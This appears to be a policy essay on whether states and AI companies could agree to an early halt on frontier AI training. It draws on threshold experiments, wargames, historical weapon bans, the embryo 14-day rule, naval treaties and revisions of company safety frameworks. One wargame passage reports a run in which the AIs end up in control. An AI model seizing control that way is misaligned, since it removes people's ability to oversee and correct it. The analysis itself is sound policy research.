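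Better science could also help if it narrowed the range of possible danger points enough. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a climate tipping point may be wrong in either direction and may leave little time to act. This resembles the evidence dilemma in AI policy.

### When groups choose their own target

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested something closer to a negotiated halt in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They put 240 people from an Australian university into groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, players could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account. If the final total fell short of the danger point, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left. Before the first and sixth rounds, each player proposed a total, and the average became the group's agreed but non-binding target.

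Some groups knew the danger point from the start. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What players knew about the danger point | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
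| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

A warning that removed 70% of the uncertainty made no clear difference, but one that removed 90% raised contributions in the second half of the game. The groups' chances also rose, from 42% to 61%, though this could be luck, since there were only ten groups of each kind.

The groups that received the narrow warning are the most informative about early thresholds, because safety was cheap for them. A total of $132, or $22 a person, would have been enough wherever the danger point lay, and each person would have kept $18 for certain. Contributing $20 each, for a total of $120, left an even chance of disaster and an average payoff of only $11. Yet the groups' proposals centred on about $120, and only two of the ten groups reached $132. When free to choose a target, most groups chose the best guess of the danger point and left no margin.

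Their actual contributions were slightly higher, averaging $124.20. The researchers' model, which assumes that each player looks after only their own interests, predicts $124.71. The players contributed about as much as was in their individual interest and withheld the last $8 or so, which would have benefited the group as a whole. Similarly, every state may want the safety margin of an early halt while none has enough reason of its own to provide it.

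Other experiments reviewed by Hurlstone and colleagues suggest ways to improve groups' chances of success. Milinski and colleagues gave groups an intermediate target to reach by the middle of the game. Contributions rose towards it, dropped sharply afterwards and then recovered, and the groups became modestly more likely to avoid the final loss. Tavoni and colleagues began with three rounds in which the software made three players contribute the maximum and three contribute nothing, which left the second three richer. Without pledges, the groups mostly kept to this unequal pattern. When players could make pledges, the richer ones could signal that they would make up the difference, and success became much more likely. A country with a lead in AI might have to make a larger concession than its rival before a common threshold looked fair.

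In both of those experiments, the players knew the final danger point. No published experiment appears to have set an agreed line short of an uncertain danger point and tested whether players respect it. Hurlstone and colleagues' agreed targets come closest, but the players chose them and could ignore them without penalty. A proper test would compare a line at the safe end of the range of possible danger points with one near the middle, and let players cross either in secret.

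### What the laboratory leaves out

The players were mostly students, and they played for small sums, with an average payment of about $20 in the Australian study. The most important difference from a halt between rival powers is that no player could win by letting the disaster happen, or use extra money to harm another player. Adding a prize for whoever went furthest past the safe level would presumably have made cooperation harder, and would have introduced the commitment problem, which these games lack. Players also saw one another's contributions after each round or at the end of the game, while a government might hide a training run for months.

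Some of the differences make the laboratory results too pessimistic. The players had no inspectors, no binding contracts and no way to punish cheating. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups also played only one game that counted. In the Australian game, where players could watch one another over ten rounds, groups facing a wide range had a 42% chance of success, compared with almost no chance in the 100–200 game.

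Experimenters also tell players how likely each possible danger point is, which nobody can do for AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups did worse without this information in some studies, while other studies found no significant effect.

### Simulated races between states

Simulations of AI races include rivalry but lack most of the experimental control. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that players who fall behind develop AI less safely, and a halt that froze a rival's lead might make this worse. Researchers can't reliably replace human players with AI to get more runs, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that leading language models adopt extreme policies in such races.

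Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play governments, such as the US and China, and leading AI companies. A full game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and the game's designers say that playing in person is more instructive than playing online. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The embargo shows how readily experienced people try to hold a rival back. The higher risk of invasion was the moderator's judgement, so it is not evidence of how China would respond.

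RAND, an American research organisation, studied decisions near a decisive capability more directly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it considered to be AGI and asked for government support.

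Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. This fits the idea that a state's willingness to stop depends on whether fear or expected advantage is stronger. But the same announcement produced both reactions, and participants weren't sure whether to believe the company's claim. A halt triggered at that moment would have depended heavily on which advisers were present. The exercise had no Chinese team to negotiate with, and it didn't test whether the same people would have accepted a limit a year earlier.

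Two games from an AI Futures tabletop exercise included attempts at a pause. In one, the instructions made the American government unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led other countries into an agreement to pause for as long as possible. China was ready to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because the alternative was probably an American victory. The pause held and humanity kept control. In the other game, China was the unusually competent and worried government. Play began about nine months before superintelligence, and China had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and unwilling to stop. Missiles destroyed data centres, and the AIs ended up in control.

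The games differed in which country wanted the pause, and that may explain the second game's result better than the apparent lateness of the halt does, though one participant thought that China should have pushed for a deal sooner and harder. In the successful game, the instructions had already settled the hardest question, whether the leading country would want to stop.

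## Weapons restricted before they were built

The students in the laboratory and the officials in the tabletop games had no real weapons to give up. Governments have sometimes given up real ones, in a few cases before anyone had used them much in battle. According to the insurance argument, rivals find it easier to make a deal while none of them knows who will win. If that is right, they should also accept limits on a weapon more readily before they know what it is worth.

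Explosive bullets, bombs dropped from balloons and lasers for blinding soldiers are the most useful test cases. Each weapon existed in some form when states restricted it, and they mainly promised not to use it in war. A halt on AI training would demand more, because states would also have to stop developing the technology.

### Bullets, balloons and lasers

The inventors of exploding bullets meant them to be fired at ammunition wagons, and the first versions exploded only when they hit something hard. By 1867, newer ones also exploded in softer targets, including people, and caused terrible wounds. Russia offered to renounce them if other countries did the same, and called a conference in St Petersburg in 1868. Nineteen states signed a declaration against explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams.

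The bullets had some military value. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for its small army, wanted to keep them for colonial wars. It obtained a clause limiting the ban to wars between the signatories ("in case of war among themselves", quoted in Finabel, 2026), so it gave up the bullets only against enemies that had also given them up.

That ban has lasted with few challenges, and states later extended it. In the 1890s a British factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making bullets that expanded in the body without exploding, so the declaration's wording did not cover them. At the 1899 Hague peace conference, other governments pushed through a ban on these too. They thought the bullets too similar to the forbidden kind and, as British commentators complained, expected the ban to hurt mainly Britain. Britain accepted it by 1907 because using the bullets was damaging its reputation.

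New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* recounts that the same conference adopted declarations against dropping explosives from balloons and against using projectiles to spread poison gas. Bombing from a balloon was very inaccurate in 1899, but delegates expected steerable airships to be more accurate before long, so they limited the balloon ban to five years. France, Germany, Italy and Russia ratified it, and Britain refused.

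By the second Hague conference, in 1907, inventors had built the aeroplane, and most of the major powers refused to renew the ban. The lawyer Arthur Kuhn argued in 1910 that states had first accepted it because aircraft had made so little progress as weapons. He thought France, Germany and Italy opposed renewal because each had since advanced in aeronautics. Britain, which had rejected the original ban, now supported it because it feared that air power would threaten its navy. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and by the end of the First World War every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities.

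The balloon ban is the closest this history comes to a controlled comparison, because the same governments considered nearly the same rule twice, eight years apart. Three of them accepted the ban when bombing from the air looked useless and resisted it when bombing looked promising. This is what one would expect if states give up weapons more easily before they see the value in them, although other things had also changed, including a worsening naval arms race. The ban also expired at about the time it began to matter.

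An opponent of an AI halt could reuse an objection raised against the declaration on gas. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer, argued that nobody could yet prove gas shells "inhumane or unnecessarily cruel", because nobody had developed them. The conference still adopted the declaration, partly because of a general belief that armies did not need gas. The proof Mahan found lacking came in the First World War, when both sides used gas on a large scale despite the ban.

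Blinding lasers took longer to attract attention. Sweden and Switzerland drafted a resolution against them in 1986, but most governments considered the idea science fiction and did nothing for years. The Red Cross kept campaigning, and in 1994 it published a pamphlet comparing the lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Early in 1995 manufacturers advertised two lasers suitable for blinding people, which led many ministries to take the issue seriously. The US Defense Department dropped its opposition and cancelled its research programme. States adopted a ban that October, and 110 had joined it by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

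Armies gave up little by agreeing to ban blinding lasers, because they saw only limited use for blinding people. They kept the lasers they valued for aiming weapons and measuring distances. The United States also insisted that the ban not cover accidental injuries from these lasers.

### Leaders that learn too late

Early bans are rare, even though a government can presumably give up a weapon more easily before it has one. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, last revised May 2026), Justin Canfil finds that this is only partly because nobody can foresee what a technology will do, and that secrecy is another reason.

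The first state to develop a technology keeps its work secret so that others can't copy it. Its rivals hide their work too, so the leader can't tell how close they are. It sees no reason to bargain while it believes its lead is safe. By the time it discovers that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is in a competition it can't win. Canfil's formal model, in which states' own behaviour determines how much they learn about each other, predicts that early control will appeal only to unusually far-sighted leaders who suspect their lead will be short.

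A small calculation with invented numbers gives the flavour of this, though it is much simpler than his model. Suppose that a lasting lead in some weapon is worth 100 to the leading state, that ending up in a world where both sides have the weapon is worth −50, and that a ban is worth 0. If h is the chance that the lead will last, racing is worth

100h − 50(1 − h)

This is positive when h is above one third. A leader that puts h at 80% expects racing to be worth 70 and turns down a ban. If a rival is close behind and h is really 20%, racing is worth −20, but the leader may not find out until both sides have the weapon. It can then propose only ordinary arms control, in which each side gives up something it already has.

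Canfil finds support for the theory in two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and in a new dataset of anticipatory agreements since 1850. In the weather weapons case, the leading state did act early.

### Giving up the weather

In 1954 the US Strategic Air Command declared that whoever controlled the weather would control the world. From 1967 to 1972 the Air Force seeded clouds over Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia to lengthen the monsoon and wash out enemy supply routes. States nevertheless agreed on a convention against the hostile use of such techniques in 1976, and 78 have joined it. The usual explanation is that the US government wanted political cover after newspapers exposed the cloud seeding.

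According to Canfil's *Can they control the weather?* (2024), the US gave up weather weapons largely because it feared the technology would fall into the wrong hands. Canfil went through hundreds of pages of declassified documents and found that the White House had been confident of its lead in the 1960s. In 1971 President Nixon's advisers expected to be able to use hurricanes in war by the end of the decade. By late 1972, however, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union was probably ahead. The CIA estimated that the Soviet programme was six times larger and that Soviet knowledge was at least equal to America's. The Soviets were behind only in hurricane control, by five to seven years.

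The US proposed a ban to make sure that nobody got the most frightening versions, rather than multiply its spending on a controversial technology that might never work. The Soviet Union agreed, probably out of the same fear. The US also used its role as proposer to protect what it was already good at. The convention covers only effects that are widespread, long-lasting or severe, which left room for rainmaking and fog control, and it doesn't stop peaceful research.

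This case is the best evidence that states can give up a weapon they expect to be valuable. It fits Canfil's theory closely, because the leading state became interested in a ban after losing confidence. The newspaper stories appeared over roughly the same years, so embarrassment may also have played a part. But embarrassment was evidently not enough by itself, because Nixon's White House had at first responded to criticism by asking for ten times as much money for further experiments.

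It is harder to say whether the convention prevented anything. Its drafters listed earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in ocean currents as examples of forbidden effects, and Opinio Juris' *ENMOD* (2026) says the convention has the reputation of an extinct bird that never flew. Canfil thinks the limits may be one reason weather control is still primitive. It may also be primitive because hurricanes are very hard to steer, in which case the superpowers gave up a capability they could never have developed.

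Governments can see more of their rivals' progress in AI than Nixon's advisers could see of Soviet weather research. Anyone can download the best open-weight models and test how far they are behind the leading ones. If the American lead is about seven months, as Finke assumes, Washington already has reason to expect China to catch up, and on Canfil's theory this should make it more interested in an early limit. But rivals cannot see developers' strongest unreleased models, and automated research might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

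The more a lasting lead is worth, the harder it is to persuade the leader to accept a ban, and the more tempting it is to cheat on a halt. If that lead were worth 1,000 in the calculation above, the leader would accept a ban only if it thought its chance of staying ahead was below about 5%. Expecting to be overtaken was enough to make a ban on hurricane warfare attractive, but a government would have to be almost certain of being overtaken before it accepted a ban on a capability that many people think would decide the whole contest.

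### The right kind of early

German peace researchers have long argued that states should restrict weapons before any state gains a significant advantage from them, an approach they call preventive arms control. Götz Neuneck, Reinhard Mutz and the physicist Jürgen Altmann helped develop it. In 2000, Neuneck and Mutz described its aim as limiting, interrupting or ending the relevant research and development, or forbidding the military operations that would depend on it. A halt on training AI models is close to the first of these options, restricting research and development.

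States have rarely practised preventive arms control. The most prominent example apart from blinding lasers is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited US and Soviet missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. In 1996 the political scientist Harald Müller offered one reason why such agreements are rare, observing that military planners won't give up a project while nobody can fully assess its potential.

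Müller's observation is evidence against the idea that ignorance makes restraint easy. Suppose a weapon has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 100 to a state and is otherwise worthless. A state that gives it up before anyone has tested it loses an expected 10. After the tests, giving it up means losing 100 if the weapon works and nothing if it doesn't. A state that doesn't know whether the weapon works is easier to persuade than one that knows it does, but harder to persuade than one that knows it is useless. Planners who hope for a breakthrough have a good reason to wait for the tests.

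An unfamiliar danger is also hard to get onto anyone's agenda. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argues that a ban has the best chance when a battle-ready weapon looks imminent, because campaigners can point to a real threat and armies do not yet depend on the weapon. The main example is the ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed to within months of seeing the products advertised, after nearly a decade of failed efforts.

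The post starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people could control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. The post proposes that states act in the short interval between these two stages.

For AI, the interval between the danger becoming urgent and the technology offering a strategic advantage may be very short. In 1995 blinding lasers became a more urgent problem without becoming much more useful, so governments grew more willing to ban them and had no new reason to refuse. A new AI model would often be both more dangerous and more useful, because military planners want many of the same abilities that alarm a safety institute. If states wait until the danger feels imminent, AI could therefore already offer them a strategic advantage.

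### Writing rules for the wrong technology

Sceptics of early regulation also object that rules written in advance tend to address a different technology from the one that is eventually built. The delegates of 1868 forbade exploding bullets, and within thirty years an army had bullets that did similar damage by expanding. The delegates of 1899 were thinking of balloons and airships, and the aeroplane flew before they met again. An early rule may also forbid too much if the technology turns out to be less harmful or more useful than expected.

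Broad wording can help a rule cover new weapons. In 1907, when the balloon ban was failing, states changed the rules of land warfare to ban bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", which covered aeroplanes without naming them. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, *System Shocks*, Canfil studied this kind of problem through two randomised experiments and seven case studies based on declassified records. He found that seemingly ambiguous language can make agreements more resilient. Specific language works well against the violations its drafters had in mind, but it makes it easier for a state to argue that something new falls outside the rule.

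A compute threshold is very specific, so developers can use better algorithms to build dangerous models without crossing it, much as the bullets from Dum Dum fell outside the wording of 1868. A clause against training "dangerously capable" models would not become outdated in this way, but it would invite a dispute about every new model, and the players in the threshold experiments cooperated only when they knew almost exactly where the danger was. It is probably sensible to have both, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

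Even the vaguer rule of 1907 did not save any cities in the following decade, but it did give later lawmakers something to build on. Legal experts drew up rules of air warfare in 1923. No government adopted them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1977 states agreed on formal rules for attacking targets on land from the air. A failed AI agreement might likewise make the next one easier to write. But 78 years passed between the balloon ban and the 1977 agreement, and if a halt fails to stop a dangerous model, there may be no chance to try again.

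### Early bans or easy bans

The comparison between early and late bans has a selection problem, because states may have chosen early bans for weapons they didn't much want. Blinding lasers and balloons in 1899 both fit this description well. If so, the bans succeeded because the weapons were unattractive, and the timing of the bans mattered little.

Early attempts to ban weapons could succeed more often than late ones even if timing had no effect. Suppose that attempts to ban a weapon that seems of little use succeed 60% of the time, and attempts to ban one that seems valuable succeed 10% of the time, whether the attempt comes early or late. Suppose also that most early attempts concern weapons that seem of little use, while most late attempts concern valuable ones, since armies tend to drop weapons that don't work.

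| Invented example | Early attempts | Late attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Share aimed at weapons that seem of little use | 80% | 30% |
| Success against weapons that seem of little use | 60% | 60% |
| Success against weapons that seem valuable | 10% | 10% |
| Overall success | 50% | 25% |

Early attempts succeed twice as often as late ones in this example, but trying earlier to restrict a valuable weapon would not make success more likely. The historical record is also less complete than the table, because nobody has a full list of the attempts that failed or the bans that nobody proposed.

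This problem applies less to the balloon ban because the weapon was the same both times. So timing can matter, at least when governments learn in the meantime that a weapon is valuable. But Britain came to favour the ban as it took air power more seriously. A state that expects a new weapon to help others more than itself has a reason to support a ban. Several of the governments that voted to ban expanding bullets had the same motive, and the US was in a comparable position on weather weapons.

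None of this helps much with the state that expects to gain most. France, Germany and Italy were moving ahead in aviation and would not renew the ban, while the United States grew more interested in a weather treaty as its confidence shrank. An AI halt needs the leading country to take part, so even sincere support from the countries behind it would not be enough.

### A technology that everyone expects to matter

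AI differs from all three of the early cases because governments, armies and investors already expect a great deal from models that nobody has yet trained, and they know that even an early halt would block those models. In 1899, hardly anyone could foresee what would follow the balloon.

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, is a better guide to this situation. The campaign began early and grew into a coalition of more than 180 organisations, and governments have discussed a possible ban at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. But the talks require consensus, the United States considers the technology indispensable to future wars, and other major powers are also investing in it. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, points out that the states most active in developing the weapons are the ones blocking a ban. Ukraine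 has meanwhile used crude autonomous drones against Russia.

Campaigners relied mostly on legal and ethical arguments, which persuaded some governments but not the technologically advanced ones. Security arguments might have persuaded those governments, for example that faster and faster weapons could escape their own commanders' control. That would also be the natural argument for an AI halt, and it works by making a government more afraid of the technology, even if the government knows its value.

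AMC Insights suggests bypassing opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons with a treaty among willing states. The model is the treaty banning cluster munitions, since using them now harms a country's reputation even if it never signed. The plan is reasonable for a weapon that many countries might buy, but it would do much less for a halt on frontier training, because the few countries able to train the models are the ones that have to stop.

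AI's civilian uses further weaken the comparison with bullets and lasers. Exploding bullets had no commercial use, but when the United States proposed abolishing all bombers at the disarmament conference of 1932–34, some governments objected that civil aviation would undermine the ban. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that states have more difficulty limiting a technology if its military and civilian versions look alike, because inspectors then have to examine it more closely, and if it is already widely used across the armed forces and the economy. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) think AI has both features to an unusual degree.

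The early bans also had no inspectors, presumably because few states were tempted to cheat. AMC Insights found that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. An AI halt would need that kind of verification. The high stakes that make states reluctant to sign might therefore also make them willing to accept proper checks, but the history of balloons and blinding lasers provides no evidence of this.

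Shaw and colleagues still favour acting before AI becomes part of military systems and hard to restrain. In April 2026 they helped bring more than 100 experts from governments, AI companies and universities to Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombining DNA. The organisers issued seven principles, including that people must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons. Governments have been more cautious. At the 2026 review of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, negotiators deleted every reference to AI from the draft text, and the conference still failed to agree on a final document.

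A rule about nuclear decisions resembles the bans that have worked much more than a halt on training does. It concerns one military use, there is no civilian market to protect, and states would be giving up something that many of their own officers may not want. States could adopt the rule in full and continue training larger models.

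## What happens when a limit is reached

Keeping an early limit requires almost no sacrifice until someone is able to cross it, so outsiders can't tell before then whether the people who accepted it meant to keep it. Their commitment is first tested when crossing becomes possible. That test would be awkward for an early halt threshold, because the first developer to cross the threshold would probably do no visible harm.

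Limits on embryo research, battleships and AI models have all been reached, and people have since changed or tried to change most of them. A change doesn't prove that a limit failed, because people may have learned that it was set in the wrong place. But people who find a limit inconvenient usually say that they have learned something, and it is hard to judge their reasons afterwards. One way to tell a justified change from giving in to pressure is to check whether the people who set the limit stated beforehand what would justify changing it, and whether those conditions were met.

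### Fourteen days

In 1984, six years after the first IVF birth, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for no more than 14 days. At about 15 days, the first sign of the body's axis appears, a faint line called the primitive streak. An embryo rarely splits into twins after that, so the committee treated this stage as the start of an individual. Other stages of development would also have been defensible limits, but 14 days had the practical advantage that anyone could count them, in a dispute where some people thought embryos had full human rights and others thought they had hardly any. Parliament wrote the limit into criminal law in 1990, and about a dozen other countries adopted similar limits.

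For three decades the rule blocked almost nothing, because embryos survived in culture for only about a week. In 2016, teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept them alive for 12 to 13 days, then ended the experiments because of the rule. Some scientists and bioethicists called for a longer limit almost immediately. They argued that the organs begin to form in the third and fourth weeks, that many miscarriages and birth defects probably originate then, and that researchers have very little tissue from this period to study.

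In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed the culture of embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It set no new limit and left the decision to case-by-case review in countries where the public and the law supported such work. The Dutch Health Council proposed a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator recommended the same in November 2024. Only Parliament can change the British limit, which is still 14 days.

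The 2021 loosening does poorly on the test. Warnock's committee had not named any discovery that would justify a longer limit, and the moral status of a 15-day embryo was no clearer in 2021 than in 1984. The main change was that scientists could now reach the limit and had good uses for research beyond it. However, the society attached conditions to any further step, which the original rule had not done.

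The professional guideline lasted five years after it began to bind, and the British statute has lasted ten so far. One likely reason is that a society can rewrite its guidelines in committee, whereas Parliament would have to reopen a bitter argument that most politicians would rather avoid. Scientists have also found ways to work around the rule. In 2023 an Israeli team grew a structure from stem cells that closely resembled a 14-day embryo. They did this without egg or sperm, so a rule that counts days from fertilisation applies poorly to it.

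Even the statute's survival is only mildly encouraging for an AI halt, because a laboratory that grew a 15-day embryo would gain some prestige and perhaps useful medicine, but not lasting power over every other laboratory.

### The escalator clause

Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936, hoping to prevent a costly race to build larger warships when older agreements expired at the end of the year. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the negotiations in January, so the remaining powers had to consider what they would do if Japan exceeded those limits.

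Under the treaty, the 14-inch limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. A separate provision, the escalator clause, let the parties exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it did so, provided they first notified and consulted one another.

Both conditions soon applied. Japan refused the 14-inch limit. Early in 1938 the three governments asked whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and it would not tell them. They invoked the escalator clause in March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons. They acted on suspicion, without proof, but Japan had in fact begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937.

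By this test, the revision was justified. The parties had stated the condition two years earlier, consulted as promised, and replaced the old limit with a new one. But the treaty failed to stop the competition. The tonnage limit rose by almost 30% before any of the three had finished a battleship under the old one, and the outbreak of war in 1939 ended what remained of the system. The test can show that governments acted in good faith, but a limit can fail even when all its signatories do so.

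Complying early also brought no reward. Britain needed new battleships quickly and ordered 14-inch guns before it knew Japan's answer. The Americans, who were moving more slowly, could switch their new ships to 16-inch guns.

An escalator clause might make an AI halt easier to sign, since Washington would know that it would not have to stay halted while a country outside the treaty trained larger models. Whether it made sense to invoke the clause would depend on why the halt existed. Building a bigger battleship restores the balance against a rival's big battleship, but if the parties had stopped because they feared losing control of AI, a second country that crossed the threshold would add to the danger. A clause that automatically released everyone would then let one violation end the whole halt. It would be safer to let the parties first use the breakout time to stop the violator, and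 release them only if that failed.

### Numbers written into law

Compute thresholds in law have had much shorter lives. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, more than any model had then used, and required the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office in January 2025, just as the leading developers were starting to reach the threshold. Grok 3, which xAI released the following month, was probably one of the first models above it. The new government rejected the policy itself, which no procedure for updating a threshold can prevent.

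California adopted the same number in September 2025 in SB 53, a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions and recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by January 2027. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the European Commission to amend its threshold of 10^25 FLOP as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also apply the Act's rules for models above the threshold to a model below it, and a developer can argue that a model above it should be exempt.

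Technical progress creates reasons both to raise and to lower these thresholds. Far more models exceed 10^25 FLOP now than when European negotiators were settling the number in 2023, and as more ordinary products cross a line, companies have a better argument for raising it. But better algorithms let developers build equally capable models below the line, so a legislature that listened only to the companies would raise a threshold that should be lowered for safety. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when California's governor signed SB 53 would have needed only 10^25 a year later.

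The American federal government has since moved from compute thresholds to capability thresholds. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Developers of those models can choose to give the government up to 30 days of confidential access before a wider release. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot see when officials change the threshold or whether they stated their reasons beforehand.

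All of these thresholds lead to reports, reviews or extra precautions. Companies would presumably fight a threshold that stopped their training much harder.

### Companies that revise their own rules

OpenAI's first framework for dangerous capabilities, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model rated High until safeguards had reduced the risk to Medium. It also barred further development of any model whose risk remained Critical even with safeguards. A revision in April 2025 removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers and allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

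If OpenAI ever uses that provision, it can show that it stated the condition in advance. But adding the provision itself loosened the framework, and the 2023 version had not mentioned competitors as a reason to do so. A company can therefore pass the test later by changing its rules before any model reaches the limit.

Google DeepMind tightened its framework in some respects during 2025. In September it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company. It also sets alert thresholds deliberately below the capability levels it worries about. However, in the February 2025 version, the company warned that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

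Anthropic has published the fullest record of its changes, in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The original 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer, so that testing would give warning before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. That may well have been true, but uncertainty about the right size is a poor reason to have no fixed buffer. Anthropic did replace it with a requirement to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. That rule later led it to add protections to Claude Opus 4 when it couldn't rule out danger.

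Eight days before it released Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet by dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that theft by an insider would not much affect those threats. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it when the standard was about to apply and had not said beforehand that such a finding would justify a change.

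### The pause that Anthropic removed

The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The new policy replaces what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls a binary trigger. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company doesn't commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't.

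People disagree about whether Anthropic had stated the conditions for this change beforehand. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. Read literally, that warning did state the conditions. But a commenter on the same piece recalled that in almost every conversation with Anthropic employees on the subject, the employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it.

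The warning was also too broad to protect much. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before any of its main competitors had one, so the condition for dropping the commitments was arguably met on the first day. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that the main problem it describes, in which one developer pauses for safety while less careful ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen", though it considered the problem likely enough to prepare for. Stating a condition beforehand is useful only if the condition might not be met and someone other than the beneficiary decides whether it has been.

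Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. These include the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close in capability and some of them are careless.

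### A threshold met on expectation

By November 2026 Anthropic was close to the threshold for automated research that the new policy had kept. The company can meet it by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet it if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In this second case, automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

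In the policy's example of a doubling, developers used to triple their compute and triple the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the combined gain in a year would be 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools kept it at the old rate, AI would have doubled the pace without crossing the threshold. Anthropic said that the threshold was meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

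The July revision took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid crossing it. Still, the company redefined a limit it may have been about to reach, which conditions stated in advance are supposed to guard against.

Anthropic's account then changed quickly, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, shows by comparing its published documents.

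| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's stated position |
|---|---|
| August | Leading indicators point to an acceleration of less than twofold |
| 26 October | The company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | It has in fact missed one in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
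| 10 November | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The October and 2 November statements and the determination all appeared in filings for Anthropic's stock market listing. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, the 2 November filing also disclosed that Anthropic was considering a policy change to preserve human control over the design of future models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

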